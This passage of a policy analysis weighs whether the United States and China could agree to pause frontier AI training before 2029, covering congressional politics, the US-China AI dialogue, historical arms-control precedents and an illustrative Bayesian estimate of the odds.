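The Fudan analysis also questions Anthropic's motives. The company had filed confidentially to sell shares three days before publishing its report, and it released two advanced models five days after. Such suspicion makes agreement harder, since rivals may see a pause as a way to protect the leader's position. But a proposal can benefit the company that makes it and still be right. A better test of Anthropic's sincerity is whether it would accept rules that would make it lose its lead.

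Muhammad Amir, a researcher at Deakin University, thinks governments no longer have the political capacity to stop AI development. In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, he argues that the methods of nuclear arms control suit AI but the means of enforcement don't, because data, chips, techniques and skilled people are spread across the world. He notes that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC made advanced phone chips within a year of the United States tightening its export controls.

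Amir's example is better evidence about export controls than about a pause. China was resisting limits that the United States had imposed to hold it back. It might behave differently under limits that applied to both countries. Chips and large data centres are also less widespread than Amir suggests, though he is right that methods and skills are widespread.

Amir prefers rules that each country benefits from obeying whatever its rivals do, such as human control over lethal decisions and emergency contact between governments. Emergency contact probably fits that description, but human control may not, because armies can gain from acting faster. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council says that China's armed forces want to use AI to do this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A country that kept humans in control would still have to worry about a rival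 that didn't.

### Trump and the new Congress

President Trump opposes a pause. He has said that the United States rejects anything that would "control or stifle" superintelligence, his term for AI in general. In September he answered calls for a slowdown by saying "whoever wins AI, wins". But he accepts some caution. In November he told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but that people had to watch it.

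The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) reports that their plans cover data centres as well as AI systems. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari wants a pause on advanced AI development to be a priority from the first day, and that Casar publicly agreed with her.

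A pause would need far more votes than the Democrats are likely to have. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to get past a filibuster. Trump, whose term runs until January 2029, promised before the election to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). Overriding a veto takes two thirds of the votes in each house, which is 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes.

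The Democrats are also divided. The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* describes disagreements over licences, liability and taxes, and says many proposals may not become law before the 2028 elections. According to the article, measures with support in both parties, such as children's online safety and controls on chip exports, are more likely to pass, but neither of these would halt training.

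Congress could instead attach AI rules to a spending or defence bill that Trump would find hard to veto. In 2015 it used a spending law to stop the Food and Drug Administration from reviewing applications to start pregnancies with edited embryos. That worked because nobody could legally start such a pregnancy without the agency's approval. AI companies don't need federal approval to train a model, so Congress would have to create that requirement first.

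Public opinion is more favourable to restraint than it was in 2022, when Maas listed public dislike of a technology among the conditions that had helped restraint in the past but seemed weaker for AI. In an NBC News exit poll, 65% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. These voters may have been thinking about jobs or electricity bills, so the poll doesn't show that they want a pause.

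### Washington and Beijing

China's government has not endorsed a pause either. When reporters asked about the calls for a slowdown in September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun warned against fearmongering and confrontation. The state-run newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's first essay a "Cold War playbook" because it proposed a global slowdown while keeping limits on China's chips.

Guo did not clearly refuse an equal pause. The question he was answering combined the calls to slow down with Amodei's claim that Chinese AI threatened American security, according to Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity*. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that the difficulty for Beijing is that it isn't obvious what cooperation would look like if the United States wants China's help with safety while denying it the best chips.

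Trump and Xi Jinping then agreed in late September to hold a regular dialogue. The White House promised a meeting by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*).

In November Bessent said the two governments had established the dialogue and were setting up a direct channel for warnings about serious AI incidents. He also expected them to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. He did not mention a limit on training.

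The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI and to allow no major operation without human involvement. VOA reports that this agreement doesn't appear in any written statement from the talks. The official Chinese account, carried by Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), is more general. In it, Xi tells Trump that the countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

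These contacts are useful even though they do not restrict AI training. In June 1963 Washington and Moscow agreed to set up an emergency hotline, and less than two months later they agreed on a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere. But they had been negotiating a test ban since 1958, whereas the United States and China have not publicly begun to negotiate a pause.

### Which conditions are missing?

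James Lewis, writing for CEPA, lists three conditions for an international agreement on AI. The parties must share a sense of danger, agree that it requires action, and be few in number. He thinks the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 created that shared sense of danger about nuclear weapons. Lewis wrote before the September summit and doubted that China and Russia would discuss the risks seriously.

The group of countries that would have to agree is small enough for a pause to be feasible, if the United States and China can persuade the other countries that make advanced chips to join. The two governments now talk about AI risks, which Lewis didn't expect so soon. Keeping existing systems in use would also spare both countries the largest immediate loss, as the missile freeze did.

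The main missing condition for a pause is that the American and Chinese governments both believe they would be better off if neither built more capable AI. Nixon doubted that germ weapons were worth having, and the naval powers wanted to stop paying for battleships. Trump and Bessent, however, believe the United States is better off building more capable AI, and Bessent calls the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Reliable checks on secret research are also missing, but engineers have little chance of getting them into foreign data centres until leaders want a deal.

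On this evidence, a binding pause by both countries before 2029 is possible but unlikely. Narrower agreements on incidents, testing and military use are much more likely, because they don't require either side to give up its next model.

Some future events would be much stronger evidence than others. Suppose someone puts the chance of a pause at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, and then learns that each country has let the other's inspectors count the chips in one of its data centres. If that is 10 times as likely if a pause is coming as if it isn't, the odds rise to 10 to 19, a chance of about 34%. Another friendly summit statement might be only 1.5 times as likely, which would raise the chance to about 7%. These figures are invented, but they show why a real concession should change the estimate more than a promise.

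A written limit on training, a shared register of chips, or an offer from the US or Chinese president to stop if the other did would be strong evidence that a pause is feasible. So would a long pause by one leading company that its competitors matched. A pause would look less feasible if China developed an independent supply of advanced chips, if developers found a way to train frontier models on small, scattered groups of chips, or if either country discovered a secret project.

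A serious accident could make a pause more or less feasible. Fear of nuclear war in 1962 helped produce agreements, but each government could see that the other was frightened too. If an AI system caused a disaster and each country blamed the other, both might decide to build faster.
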